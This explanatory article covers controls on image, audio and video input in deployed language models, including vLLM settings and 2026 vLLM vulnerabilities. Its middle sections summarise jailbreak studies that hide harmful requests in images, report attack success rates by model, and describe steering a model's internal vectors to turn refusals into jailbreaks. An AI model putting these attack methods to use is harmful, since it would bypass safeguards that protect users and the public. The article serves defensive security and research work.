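# Disabling, inspecting and routing images, audio and video in deployed language models

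## What non-text modalities are and where a deployment can control them

A modality is a form in which a language model takes in or gives out information: text, image, audio or video. Early language models handled only text, but many now accept photographs and recordings, and some produce pictures or speech. A multimodal model is a language model that accepts or produces at least one modality besides text. Companies offer such models through apps, websites and programming interfaces (APIs), each of which is called a surface. A deployment is the model in service, together with the software, settings and checks around it.

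Many of the controls on images, audio and video sit in that surrounding software, and there are three kinds. Disabling a modality means the deployment does not accept it, or does not produce it. Inspecting means a program examines the content and the deployment acts on the result. The program is usually a safety classifier, a model separate from the main one that labels content as allowed or not, often with a score. Routing means sending requests to different checks or models according to what they contain. Where each kind of control can act depends on what happens to a photo or recording after a user sends it.

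### How an image enters the model

Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. The model uses the sequence of vectors to predict one token at a time. A photo must also be converted into vectors of the same kind before the model can process it.

The photo arrives as a compressed file, such as a JPEG. A decoding program unpacks the file into a grid of pixels, and other software often shrinks the grid. According to *Vision*, Anthropic's guide to image input for its Claude models, recent models receive a 3840×2160 photo at 2576×1449 pixels, and older ones at 1456×819. Claude does not receive the file's metadata.

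The next stage is the encoder, which turns an image or a recording into vectors. Most image encoders cut the picture into small squares called patches. *From Pixels to Prompts*, a 2026 introduction to vision-language models, explains that the encoder flattens each patch into a row of numbers, converts the row into a vector, and then updates each vector using all the others, so that it carries both local detail and some information about the whole scene. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, cuts an image of 896×896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14×14 pixels, then averages the vectors of neighbouring patches until 256 remain.

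A small component, the projector, converts these vectors to the length that the language model uses for text. The last step is to insert them into the text sequence. In the small open model that *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) documents, the image vectors replace placeholders in that sequence. The language model then processes a single sequence in which some vectors came from pixels and others from text.

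### How recordings and video enter

Models process audio in much the same way. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes the steps for a model that handles text, images, audio and video. The system first resamples the recording to 16,000 measurements a second. It then computes a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. The audio encoder condenses the table into one vector for roughly every 160 milliseconds of sound, or about 375 a minute. For video, the system samples still frames, encodes them as images, and uses written timestamps to align them with the soundtrack.

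Google's Gemini models can interpret sounds such as birdsong and sirens as well as speech, according to Google's *Audio understanding*. They merge multi-channel recordings into one channel and represent each second of audio as 32 tokens.

Some newer models have no separate encoder. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 that converts raw patches of 48×48 pixels into vectors with a single matrix multiplication. Similarly, the software cuts audio into 40-millisecond chunks of 640 numbers each and projects them straight into the language model. A deployment of such a model can't check images by running a classifier on a separate encoder's output, but it can still check the file, the decoded pixels and the finished answer.

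### How models give out images and speech

A model can produce an image in two main ways, by calling a separate generator or by generating the image natively. With OpenAI's main models, the developer adds an image generation tool to the request, and a separate GPT Image model produces the image. HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni, introduced in NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), generates images natively. It predicts image tokens the same way it predicts words, and a decoder turns them into pixels. Claude does not produce images.

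Control over image output depends partly on whether the main model generates images itself or calls a separate generator. If it calls a separate generator, a deployment can disable image output by leaving out that tool, without changing anything else. It can also inspect what passes between the two models. In HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni, there is no written description to inspect at that stage because the image decoder receives only image tokens. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) describes a design called shallow fusion, which has a separate generator but feeds it the first model's internal vectors. A text filter cannot read those either. Developers still have a reason to build native models. In *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), a single end-to-end model beat a matched pair of planner and generator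 at image editing that required reasoning.

Speech can also come from a separate program or from the model itself. In the older arrangement, the model writes text and a text-to-speech program reads it aloud, so every spoken word exists first as text. Qwen3.5-Omni produces speech itself. Its Thinker writes the text of the reply, and its Talker turns that text and the Thinker's internal vectors into sound. A deployment can still check the words in the text, but it would have to inspect the audio to check the voice, its emotion or its resemblance to a real person. The Qwen Team built the Talker to clone a voice from a sample.

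### One request, from upload to answer

Suppose someone uploads a photo of two bottles of cleaning product to a chat app and types, "What happens if I mix these?" The deployment can act at seven points.

1. Refuse the file type. The server can look at the format before it opens the file. Claude accepts JPEG, PNG, GIF and WebP. An operator can shorten such a list until no image format is left on it, which disables image input altogether.

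2. Limit or convert the file. Claude takes images of up to 8,000 pixels a side and uses only the first frame of an animation. OpenAI's API rejects an image that still needs more than 30,000 patches, each 32×32 pixels, after any resizing. Cost probably explains most of these limits, but they also fix what a later check has to cover. Conversion brings a complication of its own. Anthropic warns that shrinking an image can make the text in it less legible, so a classifier that examines the original file and a model that receives the smaller copy are working from different pictures.

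3. Inspect the photo. A safety classifier scores it before the main model runs. An inspection at this stage is an input check. OpenAI provides a free classifier, omni-moderation-latest, that accepts text and images but does not classify audio, so an app that also takes voice messages needs another tool for those. The operator decides what a high score leads to: OpenAI's own suggestions include filtering the content and intervening with the account that sent it.

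4. Inspect the photo together with the question. The typed words here name no chemical, and a photo of two bottles is unremarkable. Only the pair tells a classifier what the user is asking about. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models*, note that harmful outputs can emerge from subtle interactions of this kind.

5. Send the request to a different model. A deployment could pass everything with an image attached to a model that refuses more readily, or to one that has no access to the user's email. It could also route a doubtful request to a human reviewer.

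6. Check the output. An output check inspects what the model has produced before the user receives it. Microsoft runs both the prompt and the model's reply through a set of classifiers in its Azure OpenAI service. Images give the output check a particular value: the bottles came in as pixels, but the answer about them is ordinary text, which any text classifier can process.

7. Withhold the output. Most chat services stream an answer word by word, which leaves a check little time. LiteLLM, a gateway program that passes requests from applications to many different models, has one solution. As LiteLLM's *RepelloAI Argus* explains, the gateway holds the stream back, has an outside service analyse the complete text, and then either releases the answer or returns an error. The user waits longer. With speech the wait is harder to hide, since the larger Qwen3.5-Omni model can begin to talk 435 milliseconds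 after it receives audio.

An operator who runs the model on its own machines can also act on the model's internal layers, which a company renting a model through an API usually cannot access. Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier on the activity of a single internal layer and had it trigger a refusal whenever its score reached 0.5. They tested it on two models with toxic images and harmless text. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden result, fell from 70.6% to zero for LLaVA-OV but only from 52.0% to 43.7% for Chameleon. The researchers suspect that Chameleon's internal layers do not separate safe from toxic images clearly enough for the classifier to use.

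### Why a filter for typed text misses the rest

In a request to Claude, as Anthropic's sample code shows, the typed question is in one block and the photo is in another, as a long string of characters that encodes the compressed file. A text filter cannot find the words on a bottle's label in that string. Decoding the file yields pixels and the encoder turns those into vectors, so no step writes the label out as text, but the model can still use the words. *See the Text* (2025) drew whole passages as pictures and fed them to a language model through its image encoder, in place of text tokens. Recorded speech also gets past a text filter. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) compared the internal activity of two encoder-free models with the sounds and words of recorded speech, and found the closest match with words at the ninth layer, where an input filter cannot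 inspect them. A deployment can transcribe the recording first and filter the transcript, but that is an extra inspection step built for audio, and a transcript leaves out tone of voice and most background noise. Experiments that put the same request to a model as text and as an image have measured how much less safely it responds to the image.

### When a check cannot run

Classifiers sometimes crash, time out or receive files too large for them. A check fails open if the deployment then lets the content through, and fails closed if the deployment blocks it. Two Google products handle failures of Model Armor, a service that screens prompts and responses, differently. The Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, through which developers call Gemini models, fails open, skipping the Model Armor step if the service is unreachable or returns an error. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini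 Enterprise Agent Platform* says this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses. Gemini Enterprise, a separate workplace assistant, fails closed by default, blocking all interactions with the assistant while Model Armor is failing, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise*. An administrator can change this setting.

Failing closed does not help with a modality that the check was never built to cover. LiteLLM can also send attachments to Model Armor, and it fails closed by default. LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor* gives the example of a document over 4 megabytes, which the gateway blocks because it cannot have it scanned. An attached image passes through unscanned, because the check does not handle image files and so the software registers no failure that would trigger a block.

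### How to measure a check

A classifier's recall is the share of bad items it catches. Its precision is the share of flagged items that are bad, and its false positive rate is the share of good items it flags.

If 100 of 10,000 uploaded images break the rules and a classifier flags 90 of them, its recall is 90%. If it also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless images, its false positive rate is 2%. Only 90 of the 288 flagged images break the rules, so its precision is about 31%.

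Precision depends heavily on how rare the bad items are. If only 10 of the 10,000 images break the rules, the same classifier catches 9 of them and wrongly flags about 200 others. Its precision drops to roughly 4%, although its recall and false positive rate are unchanged. Precision measured on a test set that is half bad images is therefore a poor guide to precision on a live service, where most uploads are harmless. An operator can reduce false flags by raising the score needed for a flag, but this usually lowers recall too. Some deployments instead use a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute checks everything and one that needs more checks only what the first has flagged.

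## Experiments comparing the same request as text and as an image

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, mostly with written examples, so this training may not fully carry over to requests presented as images. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, compared text and image requests in six models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. A jailbreak gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. On Claude Haiku 4.5, one visual encoding of harmful requests had an attack success rate of 40.9%, against 10.7% for the equivalent text encoding.

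The requests came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The researchers disguised each one in a picture and in text, using the same kind of disguise for both. They tried each request five times and counted it as a success if the model answered fully at least once. On a single try, the success rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 were 15.1% for the image and 4.4% for the text.

A panel of three models (Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) graded each answer as a refusal, a misunderstanding, partial compliance or full compliance. Only full compliance counted as a success, and ties went to the lower grade. The panel was unanimous on 84.3% of 3,975 answers, and only 3.8% of its disagreements were between refusal and full compliance. Two of the judges were also among the models tested, so they graded some of their own answers, though neither could make an answer count as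 a success on its own.

The study used four visual encodings. The table gives success rates in percent, with the text version first and the image version second. Encodings 2 and 3 share one text version. Encoding 4 used several variants instead of five tries, and a success on any variant counted.

| Model | Encoding 1 | Encoding 2 | Encoding 3 | Encoding 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 / 40.9 | 8.1 / 4.1 | 8.1 / 12.9 | 39.6 / 13.8 |
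| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 / 8.2 | 16.9 / 11.5 | 16.9 / 14.4 | 24.5 / 13.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 / 97.5 | 58.8 / 52.0 | 58.8 / 32.8 | 67.9 / 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 / 14.5 | 19.0 / 45.6 | 19.0 / 48.6 | no text result / 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 / 86.2 | 29.5 / 35.6 | 29.5 / 51.5 | 51.6 / 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 / 87.4 | 39.0 / 41.1 | 39.0 / 58.1 | 62.3 / 38.4 |

The image version succeeded more often in 11 of the 23 comparisons, and the text version in 12. Gemini 3 Flash and both Qwen models complied with more than 84% of requests in encoding 1, both as text and as images, so their main weakness there was the encoding itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more than twice as likely to comply with the image versions of encodings 2 and 3 as with the text versions.

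With encoding 4, the text version succeeded more often than the image version on every model with results for both. Azulay and colleagues attribute this to models misreading the images. They warn that some attacks may have failed because the models reason poorly about images, not because they are safe. If so, these attacks could become more effective as models get better at interpreting images.

### Plain requests and added pictures

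The text versions in that study were disguised too. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) also tested plainly worded requests. The study put 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, another public test set, to five models, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Typed plainly, the requests succeeded 1.3% of the time on GPT-4o, 0.6% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.3% on Qwen3-VL-8B, 6.7% on Gemma 3 4B and 8.6% on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking.

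Adding a harmless, unrelated photo made little difference. The success rate dropped to zero on the first three models and to 4.8% on Gemma, and rose slightly to 10.9% on GLM. The results changed when the image itself carried the request, with success on GPT-4o ranging from zero to 83% across five published kinds of attack image.

The five models that Chen and colleagues tested mostly kept refusing a plainly typed harmful request whatever harmless photo came with it, but at least one older model was more affected by an added image. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a blank image to typed harmful requests raised their success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model, by 28%.

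### How an image can weaken refusals inside a model

A common explanation for the gap is that safety training includes too few harmful images. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, consider this incomplete because it does not explain why a model that refuses strongly in text fails on a request with the same meaning in another form. They looked for a cause in the vector that the model computes at each layer for the last position of the request.

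They began with typed requests, all of them harmful. The model refused some and complied with others. Guo and colleagues averaged the vectors of each group and subtracted one average from the other:

refusal direction = average of refused requests − average of answered requests

Any new request then has a refusal score, which measures how far its vector points along this direction. A higher score means a stronger tendency to refuse.

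Next they estimated the effect of changing the modality. They took pairs of inputs with the same meaning, one typed and one that used images, audio or video, subtracted the typed input's vector from the other input's vector, and averaged the differences. They then removed any part of this average shift that lay along the refusal direction. The remainder, which is at right angles to the refusal direction, is the modality-induced drift.

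Inputs that consisted only of an image drifted furthest. In all three models the researchers studied, as drift increased, attack success rose and the refusal scores of refused and answered requests overlapped more, so the score predicted less reliably whether the model would refuse. The researchers call this loss of separation Safety Geometry Collapse. They measured it with a silhouette coefficient, which compares how close each item is to its own group and to the other group.

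So far this is a correlation. To test for a cause, they subtracted some of the drift from the model's vectors while it processed a request. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose each vector has only two numbers, a refusal score and an amount of drift. A typed request is at (3, 0) and its image version is at (2, 4). Subtracting three quarters of the drift moves the image version to (2, 1). The refusal score is still 2, so the correction does not push the request toward refusal at that layer. If the model now refuses more often, the change must come from how later layers process the corrected vector.

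Attack success generally fell as the correction grew stronger, and the separation between refused and answered requests partly returned. In the middle and late layers, refusal scores rose much more for harmful requests than for harmless ones. A correction that was too strong damaged the model's general abilities, probably because the drift also contains useful information about the image.

Guo and colleagues therefore built a version that adjusts the correction to each input. It applies a small trial correction, measures how much the refusal score rises, and uses a stronger correction when the rise is large. The table gives the attack success rate in percent before and after the correction, as judged by gpt-5-mini. The first three columns use Omni-SafetyBench requests that the researchers had not used to set up the correction. MM-SafetyBench is a separate test with images and text.

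| Model | Images | Video | All of Omni-SafetyBench | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 82.1 → 17.1 | 65.6 → 34.0 | 65.7 → 20.8 | 76.8 → 14.2 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 86.4 → 30.6 | 72.6 → 63.0 | 64.1 → 27.8 | 69.8 → 65.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 83.8 → 48.5 | 74.4 → 12.0 | 54.5 → 27.5 | 58.1 → 36.3 |

The correction also made harmful spoken requests succeed less often. It reduced usefulness only slightly, and no overall score on three tests of general ability fell by more than 0.8 points. These results are good evidence that drift contributes to the problem, since the models refused far more often without any new safety training. But drift, at least as measured here, is only part of the explanation, because the correction barely helped MiniCPM-o-4.5 on MM-SafetyBench, and nearly half of the harmful image requests still succeeded on the largest model.

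### A rival explanation

Wei and colleagues propose instead that the model detects that a request is harmful but fails to refuse it. They criticise earlier work for using requests whose harmful meaning appears only in the picture, because this changes the wording as well as adding an image, and because a bomb is easier to depict than fraud. They therefore kept the typed request openly harmful and added an image.

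In the three open models the researchers examined, harmless requests, refused requests and successful jailbreaks formed three distinct groups of vectors. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, a simple classifier told the groups apart almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers. Many of the harmful answers also contained safety warnings. This is weaker evidence because the researchers identified the warnings by keyword, and a model could produce such phrases as boilerplate.

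Wei and colleagues then computed the direction from refused requests to jailbroken ones and removed the part of the image's effect along it. For the most effective kind of image in one test set, this cut the jailbreak success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 84.9% to 12.4%. Conversely, pushing refused requests along this direction turned between 67.7% and 80.1% of them into successful jailbreaks. The researchers judged success by majority vote among three methods, two of which were safety classifiers.

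Guo and colleagues found that refused and answered requests overlapped, while Wei and colleagues found them clearly separated. These findings appear to conflict, but the two groups may have measured different things. Guo and colleagues looked along a single direction derived from typed requests, whereas Wei and colleagues trained a classifier on examples that included images, and it could use any direction. An image could make refused and answered requests harder to separate along the text-derived direction while leaving them separable along another.

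Both groups worked with open models of up to about 30 billion parameters, and both corrections require access to the model's internal vectors. Nobody has shown that the frontier models in the first table fail for the same reason.

### When the typed question gives the image away

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *VLSBench* that many image-safety benchmarks describe the harmful part of the picture in the typed question, so a model can refuse without using the picture. In one example, a picture of online gambling comes with a request for instructions on setting up a gambling site.

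Hu and colleagues ran a safety classifier on four benchmarks, first on each image with its question and then on the question alone. In SafeBench, the classifier labelled 54.80% of the pairs harmful, and it labelled 54.40% harmful both with the image and from the question alone. The two rates differed by less than one percentage point in all four benchmarks, so nearly every pair that the classifier labelled harmful could be identified from the text alone.

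They then built VLSBench, a set of 2,241 image-question pairs in which the question is harmless by itself. One combines a picture of drugs and syringes with a question about the best amount to use "for fast results". As with the photo of two cleaning products, the risk appears only when the picture and the words are read together.

Hu and colleagues gave three open models extra safety training, using either text alone or images with text, and compared the results on both kinds of benchmark. The table gives the percentage of safe responses for two of the three models. Llama Guard 3 judged the SafeBench responses, and GPT-4o judged the VLSBench responses.

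| Model and extra training | SafeBench | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 50.61 | 6.60 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, text only | 96.40 | 13.99 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, images with text | 99.20 | 21.26 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, none | 87.20 | 13.77 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, text only | 98.80 | 67.42 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, images with text | 100 | 78.39 |

On SafeBench, text-only training looks almost as good as training with images. On VLSBench it does worse for all three models, so a developer who relied on SafeBench would overestimate how much text training protects. Text training still produced most of the improvement on VLSBench for Qwen2-VL-7B, so a good deal of the safety training carried over to images in that model.

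The VLSBench scores have their own weakness, whatever the age of the models tested. The benchmark contains only harmful image-text pairs and counts a response as safe if the model refuses or gives a warning, so a model that warned about every picture would score 100%. The models are also old. GPT-4o scored 21.43% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 49.78%, but these scores are weak evidence about systems in use at the end of 2026.

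Azulay and colleagues kept harmful wording out of the typed part of their image tests, so this kind of leakage cannot explain their low rates. Leakage does limit what we can conclude from the low rates for plain requests in Chen and colleagues' study, because a model that refuses a harmful typed question with a landscape photo attached has shown only that it still reacts to the typed question.

### Whether harmful pictures can make a model more cautious

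Chen and colleagues paired the same harmful request with different images. On Qwen3-VL-8B, attacks succeeded 29% of the time with generated scenes that matched the request, 24% with ordinary unrelated photographs, and 17% with harmful scenes generated for some other request. This suggests that an off-topic harmful scene makes this model less likely to comply.

The evidence for that reading is weak. When the researchers averaged three runs per request, attacks succeeded 11.9 points more often with matching scenes than with mismatched ones, but this could be because matching scenes help an attack rather than because mismatched ones hinder it. In an exploratory analysis, success fell by about 2.8 points for each standard deviation increase in the scene's resemblance to the harmful request it came from. The confidence interval ran from 0.2 to 5.5 points, and a second check did not confirm the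 effect. The researchers did not test harmless generated scenes in place of the harmful mismatched ones, which would have been the most useful control.

Other models do not show a consistent pattern. Gemma 3 4B complied 60% of the time with mismatched harmful scenes and 41% of the time with ordinary photographs. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Wei and colleagues found that attack success rose as pictures showed more harmful content. Results also depend on the judge, with a second judge differing from GPT-4o mini by up to 18 points on some conditions. Alarming pictures are therefore not a reliable way to trigger refusals in a deployed model.

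Claude Sonnet 4.5's results could not help settle the question, because many requests never produced an answer from the model. The API returned an error or an empty reply to all 313 requests with one type of picture, 41.5% of those with a second type and 4.2% of those with a third. The logs do not include the reason. A simple table of results would show a perfect 0% success rate for the first type, although the model may never have processed those requests. Published figures for models behind an API can therefore measure the whole deployment, including checks that outsiders cannot observe.

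### What training can fix and what needs a separate check

Better training could probably close much of the gap for requests that a model already refuses in plain text. The drift corrections recovered refusals that the models had learned from text, and adding images to safety training improved results on VLSBench. GPT-5.2's rate also stayed below 15% on all four visual encodings, although tests through an API cannot show how much of that comes from training.

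Companies that rent a model can still write instructions for it. Hu and colleagues found that a safety prompt raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of safe responses on part of VLSBench from 6.6% to 44.5%. This is a large gain for a simple measure, but more than half of the responses were still unsafe.

Repeated attempts also help attackers. The attack success rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 15.1% with one try to 40.9% with five, so a model that refuses most of the time still needs a separate safeguard. The most promising one in these studies checks the output. Azulay and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, a small text classifier, on the models' answers to encoding 1. It flagged most of the harmful answers and rarely flagged refusals. The disguise in the request did not affect the classifier because the harmful answers were ordinary text. However, attackers can target such a classifier too,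 and it cannot check answers returned as images or speech.

Input checks are harder to get right. Two widely used detectors for unsafe images flagged none of the pictures in VLSBench, partly because such detectors are mainly built to detect sexual content, and only about 15% of the pairs fall into that category. Many of the pictures are also harmless without the question, so an input check has to examine the picture and the question together.

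Replacing an image with a written caption does not reliably make a model's responses safer. When Hu and colleagues did this for 200 image-text pairs from VLSBench, safe responses rose from 16.0% to 22.5% for Qwen2-VL-7B but fell from 17.0% to 11.5% for InternVL2.5-8B. A caption may omit the detail that makes the pair dangerous, and a model may fail to act on that detail even when the caption includes it.

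Simple measurements of an image file cannot replace interpreting its content. Chen and colleagues tested whether the compressed size of image sections could separate attack images from harmless ones. When the filter caught 80% of attack images, it also flagged 67% of harmless ones, which would make it unusable on a service where most uploads are harmless.

A product that doesn't need images can disable image input, which prevents the model from responding less safely to a request sent as an image than to the same request sent as text.

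## Switching off images, audio and video on a self-hosted server: vLLM

A company that runs a model on its own machines can switch off image input with one setting in the program that serves the model. vLLM, a widely used open-source program of this kind, loads the model onto graphics processors, receives requests through a web API in OpenAI's format and returns the answers. If a team uses a multimodal model such as Gemma 4 or Qwen3-VL for a text chatbot, the server will also accept images unless the team changes the settings.

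### The settings

vLLM sets a maximum number of images, audio clips and videos that one request may contain. According to vLLM's configuration reference, the default is 999 items for each modality, unless the code that prepares inputs for a particular model provides a lower one. The operator can change the maximum for any modality with the setting limit_mm_per_prompt. Another setting, language_model_only, reduces every maximum to zero. For a model that accepts all three modalities, the settings work like this:

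| Setting | Images | Audio clips | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 999 | 999 | 999 |
| limit_mm_per_prompt, image 0 | 0 | 999 | 999 |
| limit_mm_per_prompt, image 1, audio 0, video 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| language_model_only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting only the image limit to zero still allows video, which is a series of still images. For some models, vLLM's source code also counts images and videos as one combined type and checks the limit for that type, so a zero for images alone may have no effect. The operator should send a test image to check. Setting language_model_only avoids both problems, because the function that looks up the limit then returns zero for every modality.

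A limit of zero also saves memory, since vLLM then has no need to load the encoder for that modality.

The limits have one documented exception. A client can run the encoder itself and send the resulting vectors in place of the image. vLLM refuses these vectors by default, but if an operator allows them with `enable_mm_embeds`, they are accepted even where the limit is zero. Setting `allow_embeds` to false for a modality blocks them. The exception is easy to miss because older advice contradicts it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019*, an entry in an open database of software flaws, describes how badly shaped vectors could crash vLLM before version 0.11.1. It recommends setting every non-text limit to zero and describes this as a ban that includes precomputed vectors. An operator who follows that advice on a current version should also check that `enable_mm_embeds` is off.

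### What happens to a request that still contains an image

If the image limit is zero and a request contains an image, vLLM rejects the whole request with an error instead of ignoring the image and answering the text. The user therefore at least learns that something went wrong. The application that forwards the request should turn the error into a plain message, such as "This assistant cannot open images."

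vLLM's image limit doesn't always stop the server from downloading images. In the June 2026 source code, the asynchronous version of the image-handling step, written for handling many requests at once, checks the count first and downloads the image only if the count is within the limit. The synchronous version downloads the image before checking the count, so a server set to reject every image would still fetch each one. An operator can test for this by sending a request with the address of an image on a machine they control and checking whether the server tries to download it.

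### Requests to internal addresses

A user can give vLLM an image as data inside the request or as a web address. If the operator allows it, the user can also name a file on the server's disk. According to vLLM's *Multimodal Inputs*, the server downloads whatever is at the address, waiting up to 5 seconds for an image and 30 for a video by default. Decoding software then unpacks the file. Both steps happen before the model runs, so the model's safety training can't protect them.

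The address can also point to a machine on the company's internal network, which the server can reach but outsiders cannot. This is called server-side request forgery. vLLM's *Security* gives the example of cloud metadata services, internal addresses where a rented machine looks up details about itself, sometimes including its access credentials. Even without seeing the downloaded file, an attacker can sometimes use response times and error messages to map which internal machines and services exist, according to OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4*.

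vLLM's remedy is an allowlist, the setting allowed_media_domains, which names the only sites from which the server may download media. Until the operator supplies a list, no such restriction applies. The list has a gap of its own, because an approved site can redirect the server to a different address. vLLM therefore recommends also setting VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS to 0, which stops the server from following redirects.

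In 2026, several flaws let requests bypass even a correctly configured allowlist. In January, GitLab's *CVE-2026-24779* (2026) described a check that interpreted web addresses differently from the code that fetched them, so an address could pass the check and lead somewhere else. Averlon's *CVE-2026-25960* reports that the fix in version 0.15.1 had the same kind of mismatch on the asynchronous path, which version 0.17.0 corrected. In August, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73560* (2026) reported that the code for one model, MiMo-V2-Omni, downloaded media without checking the allowlist and could also read files on the server. Version 0.26.0 fixed this.

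If users only upload files, an operator can block the server's outgoing connections at the network level instead of relying on the allowlist. Fetching a web image can also leak data from a conversation, which is why ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode blocks web images.

### A video that could take over the server

Decoding media can do more damage than fetching it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), published on 2 February, describes two bugs that together let an outsider run commands on a vLLM server by sending it a malicious video. The flaw, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, affected versions from 0.8.3 until it was fixed in 0.14.1. A default installation requires no password, and setting an API key did not prevent the attack because one route did not check the key.

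The first bug was that when vLLM could not open an invalid image, its error message revealed a location in the server's memory. Operating systems place programs at random locations so that attackers cannot predict where anything is. According to *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the leak cut the number of possible locations from 4 billion to about 8. The second bug was in the decoder for JPEG 2000 images in the video software that vLLM uses. The decoder could write past the end of the memory reserved for it, and an attacker could use this to take control. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* links this second bug to an older flaw, CVE-2025-9951.

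GitLab states that deployments not serving a video model, which include text-only servers, "are not affected" by the vulnerability. It is unclear from this wording whether a server was affected if it ran a video-capable model with its video limit set to zero. Code that checks the number of videos before downloading them would have rejected the malicious video, but the two versions in the June source show that vLLM does not always check in that order. Red Hat lists no workaround that meets its standards, so updating was the only sure fix.

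The fix for the first bug was also incomplete. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package*, which lists vLLM's known flaws, has a later entry about error messages that still leaked memory addresses through vLLM's Anthropic-compatible API.

### Files that expand in memory

A small compressed file can take up a lot of memory once decoded. For example, an image in a single colour compresses to almost nothing, but the decoder still writes out every pixel. An attacker can use such files to exhaust the server's memory and crash it, so vLLM stops downloading any remote file that exceeds 256 MB and rejects images of more than 178,956,970 pixels before reserving memory for them.

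At four bytes a pixel, the largest permitted image takes:

178,956,970 × 4 = 715,827,880 bytes, or about 683 MiB

Pillow, the image library that vLLM uses, stores each pixel's red, green and blue values in four bytes. Three bytes would be enough and would make the total 512 MiB. A 12-megapixel phone photo takes 48 million bytes, or about 46 MiB, so the limit allows pictures nearly 15 times that size.

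The pixel limit applies to each image separately. At the default limit of 999 images, one request could in theory need 999 × 683 MiB, or about 666 GiB. The model's maximum input length would probably stop such a request, though possibly only after the server had decoded some of the images. An operator whose users ask about one photo at a time can set the image limit to 1, which caps images at 683 MiB per request.

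For audio, vLLM accepts up to 600 seconds of sound by default and stores each measurement as a four-byte number. Speech in one channel at 16,000 measurements a second takes:

600 × 16,000 × 4 = 38,400,000 bytes, or about 37 MiB

A stereo recording at 48,000 samples a second takes six times as much, about 220 MiB, which is still under vLLM's separate 256 MiB limit on decoded audio. vLLM needs this limit because it calculates a recording's length from the sample rate the file declares, so a file that declares a falsely high rate looks shorter than it is.

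Not all of these protections existed at the start of 2026, and they did not cover every route. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54233* (2026), published in June, reports that a 25 MB audio file sent for transcription expanded to about 14.9 GB, nearly 600 times its size. According to GitLab's list, the 600-second limit at first covered only transcription requests, so the same kind of file could crash a server through the chat route. In another entry, 74 extra bytes of settings in a request to a Qwen vision model raised the server's peak memory use from 2,271 to 13,629 MiB.

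### What a text-only server still has to worry about

By a rough count, 17 of the 37 flaws in GitLab's list for 2026 involve images, audio or video. Switching off media therefore removes a large share of the known attack routes, but about half of the flaws remain. One of these could put part of one user's answer in another user's response, and another let outsiders use the API without the key.

Text prompts can also trigger some flaws in multimodal serving. Red Hat (2026) reported that certain text-only prompts could crash vLLM while it served a multimodal model, in versions from 0.6.1 until the fix in 0.20.0. Because the attack needed no image, a limit of zero might not have stopped it. A team that will never need images is safer with a text-only model, if one is good enough for the job. If a multimodal model is the better choice, it is still worth setting language_model_only and installing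 updates promptly.

### Off by default or on by default

NVIDIA's Dynamo, which spreads model serving across many machines and can run vLLM on each, has the opposite default. According to NVIDIA's *vLLM Multimodal*, an operator must start each multimodal worker with the flag enable-multimodal. Without it, Dynamo rejects every request that contains media, whether as a web address, data inside the request or ready-made vectors. NVIDIA says this is to prevent "unintended processing of multimodal data from untrusted sources."

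Dynamo is also stricter about addresses. It accepts https addresses and data inside the request, but refuses plain http and any hostname that leads to a private network, unless the operator sets DYN_MM_ALLOW_INTERNAL. It handles only two video formats, H.264 and H.265, and decodes them on the graphics processor, because its standard software images include no software video decoder. Having fewer decoders leaves less code for an attacker to exploit, although hardware decoding also depends on software that can have bugs.

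The main argument for keeping images off by default is that an operator who forgets about the setting is soon reminded of it. With Dynamo, the first user to send a picture gets an error and complains, and the operator then decides whether to allow pictures. vLLM accepts the picture, so nobody has a reason to look at the setting until something goes wrong, and by then the server may have been fetching files from arbitrary addresses for months.

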